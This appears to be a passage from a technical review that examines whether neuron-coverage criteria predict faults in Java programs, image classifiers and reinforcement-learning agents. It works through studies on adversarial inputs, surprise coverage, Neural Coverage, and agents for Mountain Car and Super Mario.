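Cumulative coverage counts an element if it was active at any step of any episode. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, explain why a coverage criterion should have this form. Adding a test should never lower the score, and running the same tests in a different order should not change it. Neural Coverage, which is based on the variance of neuron outputs, fails the first requirement. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the order matters, because the score ends at 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and at 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42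 per cent.

These requirements make sense for separate tests. The trouble is that cumulative coverage also applies them to the steps within an episode, where order can decide whether the car crashes. Here are two episodes of the original driving policy, shortened to two steps each:

| | On the straight, *x* = 0.2 | At the bend, *x* = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | B: speed 0.9, brakes | A: speed 0.2, speeds up | safe |
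| Episode 2 | F: speed 0.1, speeds up | G: speed 0.8, brakes | crash |

In the first episode, the car is fast on the straight and slow at the bend. In the second, it is slow on the straight, speeds up too much and brakes too late. Both episodes turn on all three units, so neuron coverage for each is 3/3 at a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 0.5, both score 1/3. They also produce the same two activation patterns, in the opposite order. A tester who stops when these scores stop rising would have no reason to run the second episode after the first.

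Multisection coverage does distinguish the two episodes, with 6/12 for the safe episode, 5/12 for the crash and 8/12 for both together. It does so because the speeds in F and G differ from those in A and B, not because of the order.

The union of activated neurons also omits how long each neuron was active. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If it brakes for only one second, it will hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. A neuron that turns on during braking counts as covered whether the car brakes for one second or four.

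Small errors that add up are harder still to detect. A steering policy might pull the car one centimetre to the left at every step, with 90 centimetres to spare. No single action looks wrong, and the activation pattern may never change, so coverage may reach its final value at the first step. In that case, a 50-step test would pass, but a 200-step test would end outside the lane with the same coverage.

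### Criteria that include time

There have been attempts to build time into the definitions. *FalsifAI* (2023), by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, proposes eight criteria for neural networks that control machines:

| Criterion | A neuron is covered if |
|---|---|
| Instant neuron coverage | its output exceeds a threshold at least once in a time window |
| Timed neuron coverage | its output stays above the threshold for a set duration |
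| Instant and timed top-k coverage | it is among the *k* most active in its layer at one moment, or over several time steps |
| Positive and negative differential coverage | its output rises, or falls, by more than a set amount within an interval |
| Monotonic increase and decrease coverage | its output keeps rising, or keeps falling, over an interval |

Timed neuron coverage can distinguish the two braking examples. If the required duration is four seconds, one second of braking does not cover the neuron. But the tester has to choose that duration, and at 30 metres per second the car would need six seconds to stop. Timed coverage does not distinguish the two episodes at the bend. With a threshold of 0 and a duration of two steps, only *h*₁ stays on long enough in either episode, so both score 1/3.

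Differential coverage separates the two episodes. Here, a neuron counts as covered if its output rises or falls by more than 0.2 from one step to the next. In the safe episode, *h*₂ rises and *h*₁ and *h*₃ fall, so the positive score is 1/3 and the negative score is 2/3. In the crash, *h*₁ and *h*₃ rise and no neuron falls by more than 0.2, so the scores are 2/3 and 0/3. This difference gives a reason to keep both episodes in a search guided by these scores, although the scores don't identify which one is the crash.

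None of these criteria would help with the drifting steering policy, because its neurons' activations may hardly change from step to step. According to Guo and colleagues' survey, none of the eight uses training data, so any threshold above 0 makes the score depend on each neuron's arbitrary scale.

Zhang and colleagues' tool alternates between searching for tests that raise coverage and using robustness to search near those tests for a violation of the specification. They tried it on three control systems with six specifications and 18 neural-network controllers. It found violations significantly more often than Breach and S-Taliro, two established tools that rely on robustness. However, it did not always do better than a search guided by coverage of the input space, so some of its advantage may come from searching more widely rather than from observing neurons over time.

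### What a silent neuron reveals

High coverage may not show that a policy is well tested, but a defender of coverage can still argue that a low score is a useful warning, because a neuron that no test has turned on means that something is untested.

This is correct for ReLU units and a threshold of 0. Suppose the test set contains only A and F, so that *h*₃ is off in both tests. Its output weight is then multiplied by 0 each time, and could be −1, −0.3 or +5 without changing the outcome of either test. The tests therefore provide no evidence about the weight, which makes it very close to a line of code that never ran. The inactive unit also points to a real gap in the test set, because neither test has a speed above 0.5.

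Adding state B turns *h*₃ on and completes neuron coverage, but this is only partial evidence of correct behaviour. Let *w* be the output weight of *h*₃. The car brakes in state B if 0.11 + 0.4*w* is negative, so *w* must be below −0.275. It brakes in state G if 0.14 + 0.3*w* is negative, which requires *w* to be below about −0.467. A policy with *w* between these two values, such as the weak-braking policy with *w* = −0.3, passes tests A and B with full coverage but fails at the bend. Covering a neuron therefore shows only that the tests place some limit on its output weights, which they do not do for an uncovered neuron.

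The warning becomes unreliable when the threshold is above 0. At 0.5, state B leaves *h*₃ uncovered even though *h*₃ determines the action. After the rescaling of *h*₁, coverage at that threshold is zero, although the policy behaves exactly as before. Units with a smooth activation function such as tanh almost never output exactly 0, so they have no clear off state and any threshold is arbitrary.

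A missing activation pattern is also weaker evidence than a silent neuron. States A, B, F and G never turn on all three units together, as a state with *x* > *v* > 0.5 would. Each unit's output weight has affected the score in at least one of these tests, so the tests give some information about all three units, but not about their combined effect.

Even a reliable warning about a neuron that tests never activated may not point to a fault. The neuron may be off in every state the agent can reach, in which case its output weights don't affect the agent's behaviour. To find out, a tester has to search for an episode that activates it, which is difficult because the tester can reach a chosen state only through the agent's own actions.

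The warning may also come too rarely to be very useful. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100 per cent neuron coverage. Once every neuron has been activated, the warning cannot occur again, however many situations remain untested. It is most useful early in testing, when a small test set leaves out a whole kind of situation, such as fast driving.

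In the driving example, a tester could have found the same gap from the recorded speeds, without access to the network. That is harder with camera images, because there is no short list of quantities to check. A neuron that never activates might point to a kind of image that nobody thought to include, but the tester would still have to work out what kind.

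## Whether coverage predicts faults in programs and classifiers

The examples in the last section show that high coverage can accompany incorrect behaviour, but not how often it does. To test whether coverage predicts faults, researchers build many test sets, compute the coverage of each, and check whether the sets with higher coverage find more faults. They first did this for ordinary programs, where test-set size confounded the results because larger sets tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults. The same problem later affected the work on neural networks.

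### Java programs and the number of tests

For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test sets for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. Each set was a random sample of the tests written by the program's developers. The sets contained 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, with 1,000 sets of each size.

The researchers measured fault finding with mutation testing. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a negated condition. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

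They measured agreement between coverage and killed mutants with Kendall's τ. For two test sets picked at random, τ is the chance that the one with higher coverage also kills a larger share of mutants, minus the chance that it kills a smaller share. These are the figures for statement coverage across all sizes:

| Program | τ, all mutants | τ, only mutants in code the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (office documents) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
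| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A τ of 0.94 means that the set with higher coverage does better in 97 per cent of pairs. But a test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs, so sets with higher coverage have a built-in advantage in the middle column. The last column removes this advantage by using the share of mutants that each set kills in the code it runs. On HSQLDB, sets with higher coverage did worse by this measure, because they ran a lot of code without checking it closely.

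Neither column accounts for the number of tests in each set, which can make coverage appear to predict fault finding even when the two are otherwise unrelated. Suppose every test has a 5 per cent chance of running any given statement and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of exposing a fault. Ten tests then cover 40 per cent of the statements on average and find the fault 18 per cent of the time. A hundred tests cover 99 per cent and find it 87 per cent of the time. Coverage and fault finding rise together here only because both depend on the number of tests.

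Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also compared only test suites of equal size, and the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, counting all mutants, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage criterion, so coverage was still informative there. In general, the correlations were moderate when all mutants were counted and low when only mutants in code the tests ran were counted.

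Stronger criteria didn't help. The study also measured decision coverage and modified condition coverage, which requires every combination of conditions, but all three criteria ranked the test sets in nearly the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can point to under-tested code but that a coverage percentage is a poor target. They also note that their test sets rarely reached the very high coverage at which some older studies had found that the relationship first appears.

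### The case against holding size fixed

At the same 2014 conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They studied the complete test sets of 250 Java projects instead of random subsets. Statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed, and adding the number of tests to their statistical model did not improve its predictions.

Six years later, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile the two results in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that experimenters shouldn't treat test set size as a confounder to hold fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that. Adding tests may also find faults partly because it raises coverage, and comparing only test sets of the same size removes that effect along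 with any spurious one.

They also have a statistical objection, which applies when the outcome is whether a test set found one particular fault. Even a perfect predictor can't have a correlation of 1 with a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the share of test sets that find the fault and the predictor is normally distributed, the correlation can't exceed

*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The limit is 0.80 when half the sets find the fault and 0.58 when 10 or 90 per cent do. In one real case, 23 of 6,068 available tests exposed a fault in the Closure compiler. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91 per cent of the time, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56, and a researcher using the usual labels would call a perfect relationship "moderate". Among the 231 real faults they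 examined, 15 per cent had a limit below 0.1 at that test-set size.

This limit doesn't undermine the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants killed instead of a single yes or no, but a related problem may affect them. Joda Time has 3,857 tests, so any two subsets of 3,000 share at least 2,143. Such subsets have nearly the same coverage and kill nearly the same mutants, which leaves little variation to correlate. This explanation is less convincing for the subsets of three tests, which rarely overlap.

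The two 2014 papers also compared different things. Gopinath and colleagues compared projects, and a team that tests carefully will probably have both high coverage and tests that kill many mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test sets for the same program, which is closer to the decision a tester faces with one trained network. If each test takes 18 seconds, as in CARLA, the tester can run only a fixed number of tests and needs to know whether coverage is a good way to choose them. Comparing sets of equal size is a reasonable way to find out, even if it doesn't reflect how developers write unit tests.

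### What counts as a fault in a classifier

Neural networks have no agreed equivalent of a mutant. Most studies use adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. They are easy to produce in large numbers, but they measure resistance to deliberate manipulation. Someone testing a driving system may care more about the network's mistakes on unaltered photographs.

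Kim and colleagues know of little or no work that evaluates coverage on anything but adversarial inputs. They argue for a broader view that includes developers' mistakes, such as errors in the training code or badly chosen settings. Two of the studies below include other outcomes, one using unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong and the other using a backdoor planted during training.

### Nine networks at a fixed test-set size

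When researchers proposed criteria such as multisection coverage, they often supported them by adding adversarial inputs to a test set and showing that coverage rose. But this also doubled the number of tests. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked whether the extra inputs had to be adversarial. They began with 5,000 small photographs and the classifier ResNet-20, and measured multisection coverage:

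| Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did, so the original experiments can't show that coverage responds to adversarial inputs.

In their main study, Chen, Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size. They used nine pairs of a network and a data set: six image classifiers, two networks that steer a car from camera images, and one that recognizes spoken words. Each test set mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They made 500 sets for each combination of network, attack method and set size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), then correlated each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs.

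They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, and called a correlation moderate from 0.4 upwards. With four attacks on each image classifier, two on each steering network and one on the speech network, there are 29 cases. Counting their results for sets of 1,000 gives:

| Criterion | 0.4 or higher | Between −0.4 and 0.4 | −0.4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 0 | 27 | 2 |
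| Top-3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 1 | 21 | 7 |
| Boundary | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| Strong activation | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Distance-based surprise | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The first five criteria are structural. Distance-based surprise has only 25 cases because it doesn't apply to the steering networks, whose output is an angle instead of a class. The smaller test sets led to the same conclusions.

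Neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation. Top-3 and multisection coverage had more strong negative correlations than positive ones, so a set with more adversarial inputs often had lower coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute this to adversarial inputs lying in the same regions as ordinary ones, which means that criteria that only record which regions a test reaches can't distinguish the two. This explains the correlations near zero but not the strongly negative ones.

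The most extreme results come from Chauffeur, one of the steering networks, when the attack blocks part of the camera image. Multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99 with the share of blocked images, while strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.81 on the same test sets. This may be because blocked images look more alike, so their neuron outputs spread over fewer sections, even though a few neurons go beyond their usual range. Testers could use a correlation of −0.99 to make predictions only if they knew in advance that it was negative. The sign changes with the network and the attack, and testers can't determine it without first finding the faults that coverage was supposed to predict.

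Sign-sign coverage, the adaptation of MC/DC, was too slow for the main study, so Chen, Yan and colleagues checked it on one image classifier and one attack, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images. The correlation was −0.54. This is a single case, but it gives no reason to think that the criterion's greater complexity makes it a better predictor.

### Ordinary mistakes

Chen, Yan and colleagues also correlated coverage with the share of inputs that each network got wrong. For the mixed test sets, the results hardly changed, because most errors were on adversarial inputs.

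They then made test sets from ordinary inputs only. Across all seven criteria and nine networks, about 74 per cent of the correlations were not statistically significant, 21 per cent were weakly positive and 5 per cent were negative. No correlation was moderate or stronger, even for the two surprise criteria. The researchers attribute this to many of the networks making so few mistakes on ordinary inputs that the error rate was nearly the same in every test set.

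That explanation fits the digit classifier, which was 98.7 per cent accurate. It can't be the whole explanation for VGG-19, which got about 35 per cent of its photographs wrong. Even so, random sets of 1,000 photographs nearly always contain between 32 and 38 per cent errors, so coverage had little variation to predict. In the mixed sets, by contrast, the share of adversarial inputs ranged from almost none to almost all. The result shows that coverage can't identify which of two random test sets contains slightly more errors, but it leaves open whether coverage could distinguish sets that differ more, such as photographs taken by day and by night.

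The share of wrong answers is also a questionable measure of a test set's quality. A set of 1,000 nearly identical copies of one misclassified photograph would get a perfect score, but a developer would learn about only one problem from it. Coverage criteria are supposed to reward variety, so a good one should give this set a low score. Chen, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether different errors came from the same underlying defect, because sorting them would take a lot of manual work. Mutation testing of Java programs avoids this problem because a test set gets credit for each mutant only once.

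The weak correlations contradict the claim, used to support several criteria, that higher coverage indicates more adversarial or error-revealing inputs in a test set. They don't, however, prove that structural coverage fails to measure variety.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, did best in the study. It measures how far a chosen layer's outputs on a test differ from its outputs on the training data, rather than which neurons the test turns on.

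There are two ways to measure the surprise of one input. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training data fills each part of the space of neuron outputs, and gives a high surprise to an input in a sparse part. The distance-based version has three steps:

1. Find the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts for the new input, and measure the distance between their neuron outputs.
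2. From that training input, measure the distance to the nearest training input of any other class.
3. Divide the first distance by the second.

We can compute this for the small driving policy, treating its two actions as classes. Suppose states A and B are the training data. The policy speeds up in A, where the hidden outputs are (0.8, 0.4, 0), and brakes in B, where they are (1.1, 0, 0.4). The distance between these points is 0.64.

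State G is the fast approach to the bend, with outputs (1.4, 0, 0.3). The original policy brakes there, so the nearest training state with the same action is B, at a distance of 0.32. The surprise is 0.32/0.64, or about 0.49. The weak-braking policy wrongly speeds up in G, so the comparison is with A, which is 0.78 away, and the surprise is 1.22. Distance-based surprise distinguishes the two policies because it uses the action that the network chose, whereas no structural criterion in the last section could distinguish them from their hidden layer, where the outputs are identical.

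To turn surprise into coverage, the tester picks a lower and an upper limit, divides the range between them into equal sections, and counts the sections that contain at least one test. This step can discard the useful information. Suppose the test set is F and G, and the range from 0 to 2 is divided into four sections. State F, the slow start on the straight, has a surprise of 0.91 under both policies, which puts it in the second section. G is in the first section under the original policy and the third under the weak-braking one, but coverage is 2/4 under both.

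Chen, Yan and colleagues found the same with VGG-16. Many adversarial images had higher surprise than ordinary ones, but their surprise values were so similar to each other that they fell into a few sections and added little coverage. For the most difficult image sets, surprise often failed to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. Surprise depends on the class the network predicts, and these networks were wrong about 30 to 35 per cent of the time.

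The choice of upper limit is a further problem. In the main study, the limit was the highest surprise among all the test inputs, as the method's inventors had suggested. The limit is also meant to filter out irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic-sign recognition. To imitate this filtering, Chen, Yan and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude roughly the top tenth of values and repeated the experiment on four of the classifiers. The correlation for likelihood-based coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for one attack on the digit classifier, and from 0.71 to −0.86 for the same attack on ResNet-20. In total, 15 of the 16 correlations for likelihood-based coverage were now negative.

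The reversal makes sense if adversarial inputs are usually the most surprising. Lowering the limit then excludes more tests from a set with many adversarial inputs, and the remaining tests cover fewer sections. A tester who uses the filter as intended could therefore turn a good predictor into one that predicts in the wrong direction, and there is no guidance on where to set the limit.

### Evidence in favour of structural coverage

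Usman and colleagues also held the number of tests fixed but obtained better results. In one experiment, they made sets of 800 images of handwritten digits, with between one and ten different digits in each set. Coverage was highest on the sets with all ten digits for 11 of their 14 criteria and settings. The other three did not vary, as neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 was always 100 per cent, and sign-sign and sign-value coverage were always zero. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97.5 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in variety.

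In a second experiment, they replaced up to 10 per cent of a set of 1,000 digits with adversarial versions. Coverage rose in ten of the 14 settings, which seems to contradict the study of nine networks. The attack may explain part of the difference. Usman and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error, and their main results are for the strongest of five levels. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that this method favours boundary and strong activation coverage because it is not designed to keep the altered image close to the original. Heavily altered images push neurons beyond their usual range more easily.

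Usman and colleagues also summarize their results in a way that hides the size of the effects. They divide each change in coverage by the largest change for the same criterion, so a criterion that rose by 0.1 percentage points can look as sensitive as one that rose by 50.

Their third experiment involves a defect in the network itself. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the network learned to read any digit with such a square as a 7. Then they replaced up to 10 per cent of the test images with images containing the square. Coverage rose for five of the 14 settings, stayed about the same for five and fell for four. The five that rose included multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. No version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC criteria detected the change.

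Usman and colleagues also counted how many tests covered each element, and the counts may help explain why boundary coverage responded. With only clean images, no neuron went beyond its training range in more than about one test. With 100 images containing the square, one neuron did so in about 65 tests, while the average for strong activation was 0.07 tests per neuron. A few neurons therefore seem to react much more strongly to the square than to ordinary digits. A developer who investigated those neurons might discover the backdoor. The coverage percentage doesn't identify them, because it counts a neuron the same way whether one test or 65 push it beyond its range.

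### Neural Coverage and the dispute about it

Neural Coverage, the threshold-free criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed, has some of the most favourable results. They couldn't compare its values directly with percentages from other criteria, so they built test sets whose correct order they believed they knew, and checked which criteria reproduced it:

| Comparison | Expected order |
|---|---|
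| 10,000 real images against the same number of noisy copies of 100 images | The real images score higher |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images against 10,000 such copies | The larger set scores higher |
| Adversarial images that fool the network against ordinary test images | The adversarial images score higher |
| 10,000 ordinary images against 1,000 altered images that don't fool the network | The ordinary images score higher |

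Many criteria passed the third comparison, but only Neural Coverage passed the fourth. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria react to any adversarial alteration, whether or not it reveals a fault.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues challenged the expected rankings of test sets by coverage. They see no reason why a test set of only adversarial images should have higher coverage, since it may expose many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. Altered images that don't fool the network may also be valuable, because they lie closer to the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the network could go wrong.

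To test the second point, they used a tool that imitates developers' mistakes to produce 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them and the altered images detected 46. Altered images can therefore be useful tests, but a difference of two is too small to show that they are better. The paper describes the altered set as a modified version of the full test set but doesn't give its size. Yuan and colleagues had expected a lower score for their own altered set partly because it was a tenth the size of the ordinary one.

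Kim and colleagues also questioned whether noisy copies lack variety. They compared histograms of neuron outputs and found that copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave nearly the same distribution as the full test set. The distribution for copies of 100 images from a single cluster was almost 200 times further from that of the full test set. The network may therefore respond to noisy copies in many different ways, even if a person sees the same 100 pictures repeated. The ranking that Yuan and colleagues assumed thus depends on how one measures variety.

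Other objections concern the score itself. It has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. It is also a sum over all layers, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total. Within a layer, the sum of the covariances doesn't show which neurons vary together. A layer in which the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third can have the same score as one in which only the first and third vary together.

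Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the neuron outputs fill. In their example, two such layers with equal sums have determinants of 56 and 48. They admit that this change would not solve the other problems. It would also introduce a new one, because a single neuron with the same output on every test, such as a ReLU unit that always outputs zero, would reduce the whole layer's score to zero. The score would also be zero whenever there are no more tests than neurons.

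Two members of the group, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing criterion. This gives them a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't affect the validity of the mathematical objections in their critique.

### Coverage as a goal for the search

All the experiments so far use coverage to judge finished test sets. Yuan and colleagues also used Neural Coverage to guide test generation and reported that it outperformed other criteria. Kim and colleagues consider this part of the study well designed and agree that the score could be useful for guiding a search, where its lack of an upper limit matters less. However, the score can still fall when a tool adds tests.

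The evidence for using the older criteria as guidance is less encouraging. Chen, Yan and colleagues describe a preliminary study by Li and colleagues on two data sets, which suggested that coverage-guided tools' search for adversarial inputs may contribute more to finding errors than coverage does. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can accompany finding fewer faults.

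Unnatural inputs are less of a problem for an agent if the search changes only the starting configuration. But the search may still favour strange configurations, and increasing neuron coverage does not necessarily bring the agent closer to failing.

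## Neuron coverage measured on reinforcement-learning agents

The studies of classifiers compared hundreds of test sets on the same network, but no study on that scale seems to exist for reinforcement-learning agents. The direct evidence consists mainly of two workshop papers, from 2020 and 2024, that report neuron activity recorded while an agent ran. A paper on coverage-guided fuzzing may also count as direct evidence, depending on what its tool covers.

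### Two networks on Mountain Car

Trujillo and colleagues, who defined the four measures of coverage over an episode, published their preliminary study in 2020. They used two open-source agents for Mountain Car, which they call Model A and Model B. Both are deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward the agent can expect after taking each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

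Model B receives the car's current position and velocity and has two hidden layers. Model A receives the states before and after the latest action and has four hidden layers, one of which only passes on the output of the layer before it. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the flag gave 10. Model A's original code did not adjust the reward at the flag, and the model never learned to drive the car up the hill, so the researchers gave it the same reward as Model B.

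Each model went through five stages of 1,000 training episodes. Whenever a training episode reached the flag, the researchers ran 20 test episodes. The number of test episodes therefore reveals how many training episodes succeeded:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful training episodes, out of 5,000 | 1,863 | 3,712 |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes that reached the flag | 42% | 77% |
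| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Average cumulative coverage in testing | 50% or 52% | 56% or 60% |
| Correlation of per-step coverage with reward (Pearson) | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| The same (Spearman) | −0.07 | −0.56 |

The paper reports that coverage dropped by 45 and 30 per cent from training to testing. These figures could be percentage points or proportions of training coverage, so test coverage has two possible values.

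Model A had higher coverage than Model B in training but a lower success rate in testing. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that good neuron coverage does not necessarily mean success at the task. This is true, but they compared only two networks, which differ in their inputs and depth. A measure unrelated to success would have an even chance of ranking them wrongly. In testing, Model B had both higher coverage and a higher success rate, which is equally weak evidence that coverage does track success.

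Using more networks would not solve the main problem, which is that success rate describes the agent, while coverage is supposed to describe the tests. Thorough tests should have high coverage whether the agent passes or fails, so a good agent and a bad one with equally thorough tests should have similar coverage but different success rates.

The researchers tested each model at many points during training, but only just after it had reached the flag. Each success rate, including Model A's 42 per cent, is therefore an average over many versions of the model's policy, selected because each had just succeeded once, rather than the success rate of a finished agent.

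Coverage dropped from training to testing, when only the output layers activated all their neurons. One possible reason is that a policy that has just succeeded takes the car through fewer kinds of state than one early in training does. Another is that some neurons were active only under earlier weights and had since stopped responding to any state the car reaches. Cumulative coverage can't show whether the tests were narrow, as the first explanation implies, or whether no test could have activated more neurons, as the second implies.

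### Coverage and reward

The correlations use per-step coverage, so they don't show whether a test set that activates more neurons in total is better or worse. In Model B, episodes with more neurons active at once tended to earn less reward. A linear fit accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in reward (0.56²) in Model B, but less than half a per cent in Model A.

In Mountain Car, the episodes with the lowest reward are the ones that fail. If a finished agent showed a correlation of −0.56 between per-step coverage and reward, a tester could therefore look for failures by steering towards episodes with high per-step coverage. The negative correlation counts against coverage only if coverage is meant to indicate that the agent is doing well, and an adequacy criterion isn't meant to do that.

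However, the result isn't a good argument for coverage, because the correlations appear to come from training, when the policy keeps changing. Any quantity that steadily rises or falls as the agent learns will correlate with its rising reward. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that exploration links coverage to reward, since extensive exploration gives the best coverage but also leads the agent to try many actions that don't help it reach the flag.

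If "exploration" means random actions, the training schedule makes this explanation unlikely. The probability of a random action started at 1 and fell by 0.05 after each episode until it reached 0.01, where it stayed. Heavy exploration therefore lasted for about 20 of the 1,000 episodes in each stage, or about 100 episodes over all five stages. Yet 3,137 of Model A's training episodes and 1,288 of Model B's failed, so nearly all the low rewards came after those early episodes. There is also no obvious reason for exploration to raise the number of neurons active at one step, though it should raise the number that have ever been active.

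The changing weights are a more likely common cause, and we can work out their effect for the output layer. Suppose that a neuron counts as active when its output is above 0 and that the output neurons can be negative, as is usual in a deep Q-network. Both models discount future reward by 1 per cent per step. If the car is *k* steps from the flag, the correct estimate for the best action is

10 · 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ − (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᵏ⁻²)

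This is 0.49 at ten steps from the flag and −0.52 at eleven. In a perfectly trained network, all three output neurons would therefore be off until the last ten steps of an episode. In an untrained network, the outputs are usually close to zero and can have either sign, so some of these neurons would be on much of the time. They would switch off as the network learned and the reward went up, producing a negative correlation.

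In Cart Pole, where the agent earns +1 for each step that the pole stays up, the correct estimates are positive. Learning would then activate the output neurons and make the correlation positive. The sign of the correlation depends on whether the designers chose to reward or penalize each step, not on the quality of the tests.

This can only be part of the explanation, because three output neurons contribute little to the coverage of the whole network, and the correlations appear to be strongest in the first layer. Across the layers, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.62 in Model B and from 0.02 to −0.36 in Model A. No layer in either model had a positive correlation above 0.06 by either method, although Trujillo and colleagues had noticed that the plot of last-layer coverage looked like the plot of reward.

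The test episodes offered a better comparison. If the weights stayed fixed during each batch of 20, as one would expect in testing, the researchers could have compared successful and failed episodes of the same policy. That would have removed the effect of training and shown whether an agent's neurons activate differently when it is about to fail.

### How a preliminary result became a reason not to test

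Trujillo and colleagues wrote that neuron coverage is not enough to draw substantial conclusions about the design or structure of these networks, and they called for larger studies on other tasks.

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) describe the same study in stronger terms. They say it shows that neuron coverage is not correlated with reward and concludes that coverage is unsuitable for guiding agent testing. They give this as their reason for not comparing STARLA, their search tool, with a search guided by neuron coverage.

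But Trujillo and colleagues did find a correlation (−0.56), and they never used coverage to guide a search. The missing comparison would also have been fairly easy to set up, because Zolfagharian and colleagues trained their own deep Q-networks, including one for Mountain Car, and so had access to the neurons.

Lack of access to an agent's network is a better reason to leave neuron coverage out. STARLA is meant for testers who have some of an agent's training data but can't see inside its network. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* presents CureFuzz, which also treats the agent as a black box. The paper notes that users often reach an agent through another company's service, and that inspecting the internals of a model with millions of parameters can be overwhelming. These are good reasons to want a method that works without access to neurons, but they don't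 show how well neuron coverage would work for a developer who has that access.

More recent work has the same gap. Lin and colleagues compared their 2026 tool with random testing and four other methods, and none of the six uses the activity of the agent's neurons. If researchers compare each new method only with those in earlier papers, a method that one paper left out for a weak reason can be missing from comparisons indefinitely.

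### Super Mario Bros.

In the workshop paper *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) tested an agent that plays Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a course of enemies and pits. They selected test cases in several ways and compared the resulting test suites on failure detection and neuron activation.

The selection relied on a Markov decision process obtained by model learning, which builds a simplified model of a system from records of its behaviour. It groups similar situations into a limited number of states and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A tester can then use the model to decide which runs are worth trying. Suppose Mario falls into one particular pit in 3 of 20 recorded attempts but fails elsewhere in only 1 of 200. Tests that lead to the pit would then find a failure 15 per cent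 of the time instead of 0.5 per cent, and this calculation requires no information about the agent's neurons.

Tappler and Lorber found that selecting test cases intelligently led to more failures but not necessarily to high neuron coverage. This result is more relevant than a correlation with reward because it compares whole test suites and counts failures. A tester who chose between such suites by neuron coverage could reject the one that exposes the most failures.

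Here, "does not imply" means only that better suites do not reliably have higher coverage. They may still tend to have higher coverage. The result also comes from one agent in one game.

A suite might also find many failures with low coverage because it keeps finding the same one. If the selection sends Mario to the same pit 50 times, the suite might record seven or eight failures while activating much the same neurons on each run. Those failures would show a developer only one weakness, so low coverage would be a fair description of the suite. Ruling this out would require counting the different kinds of failure as well as the total.

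### Fuzzing with an unspecified kind of coverage

*Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result for coverage guidance. On various benchmark tasks, its tool, DRLFuzz, generated about 60 per cent more failing cases than random search, and the cases were 4.6 to 14.1 per cent more diverse. Further training on these cases removed failures caused by too little exploration in the agent's original training.

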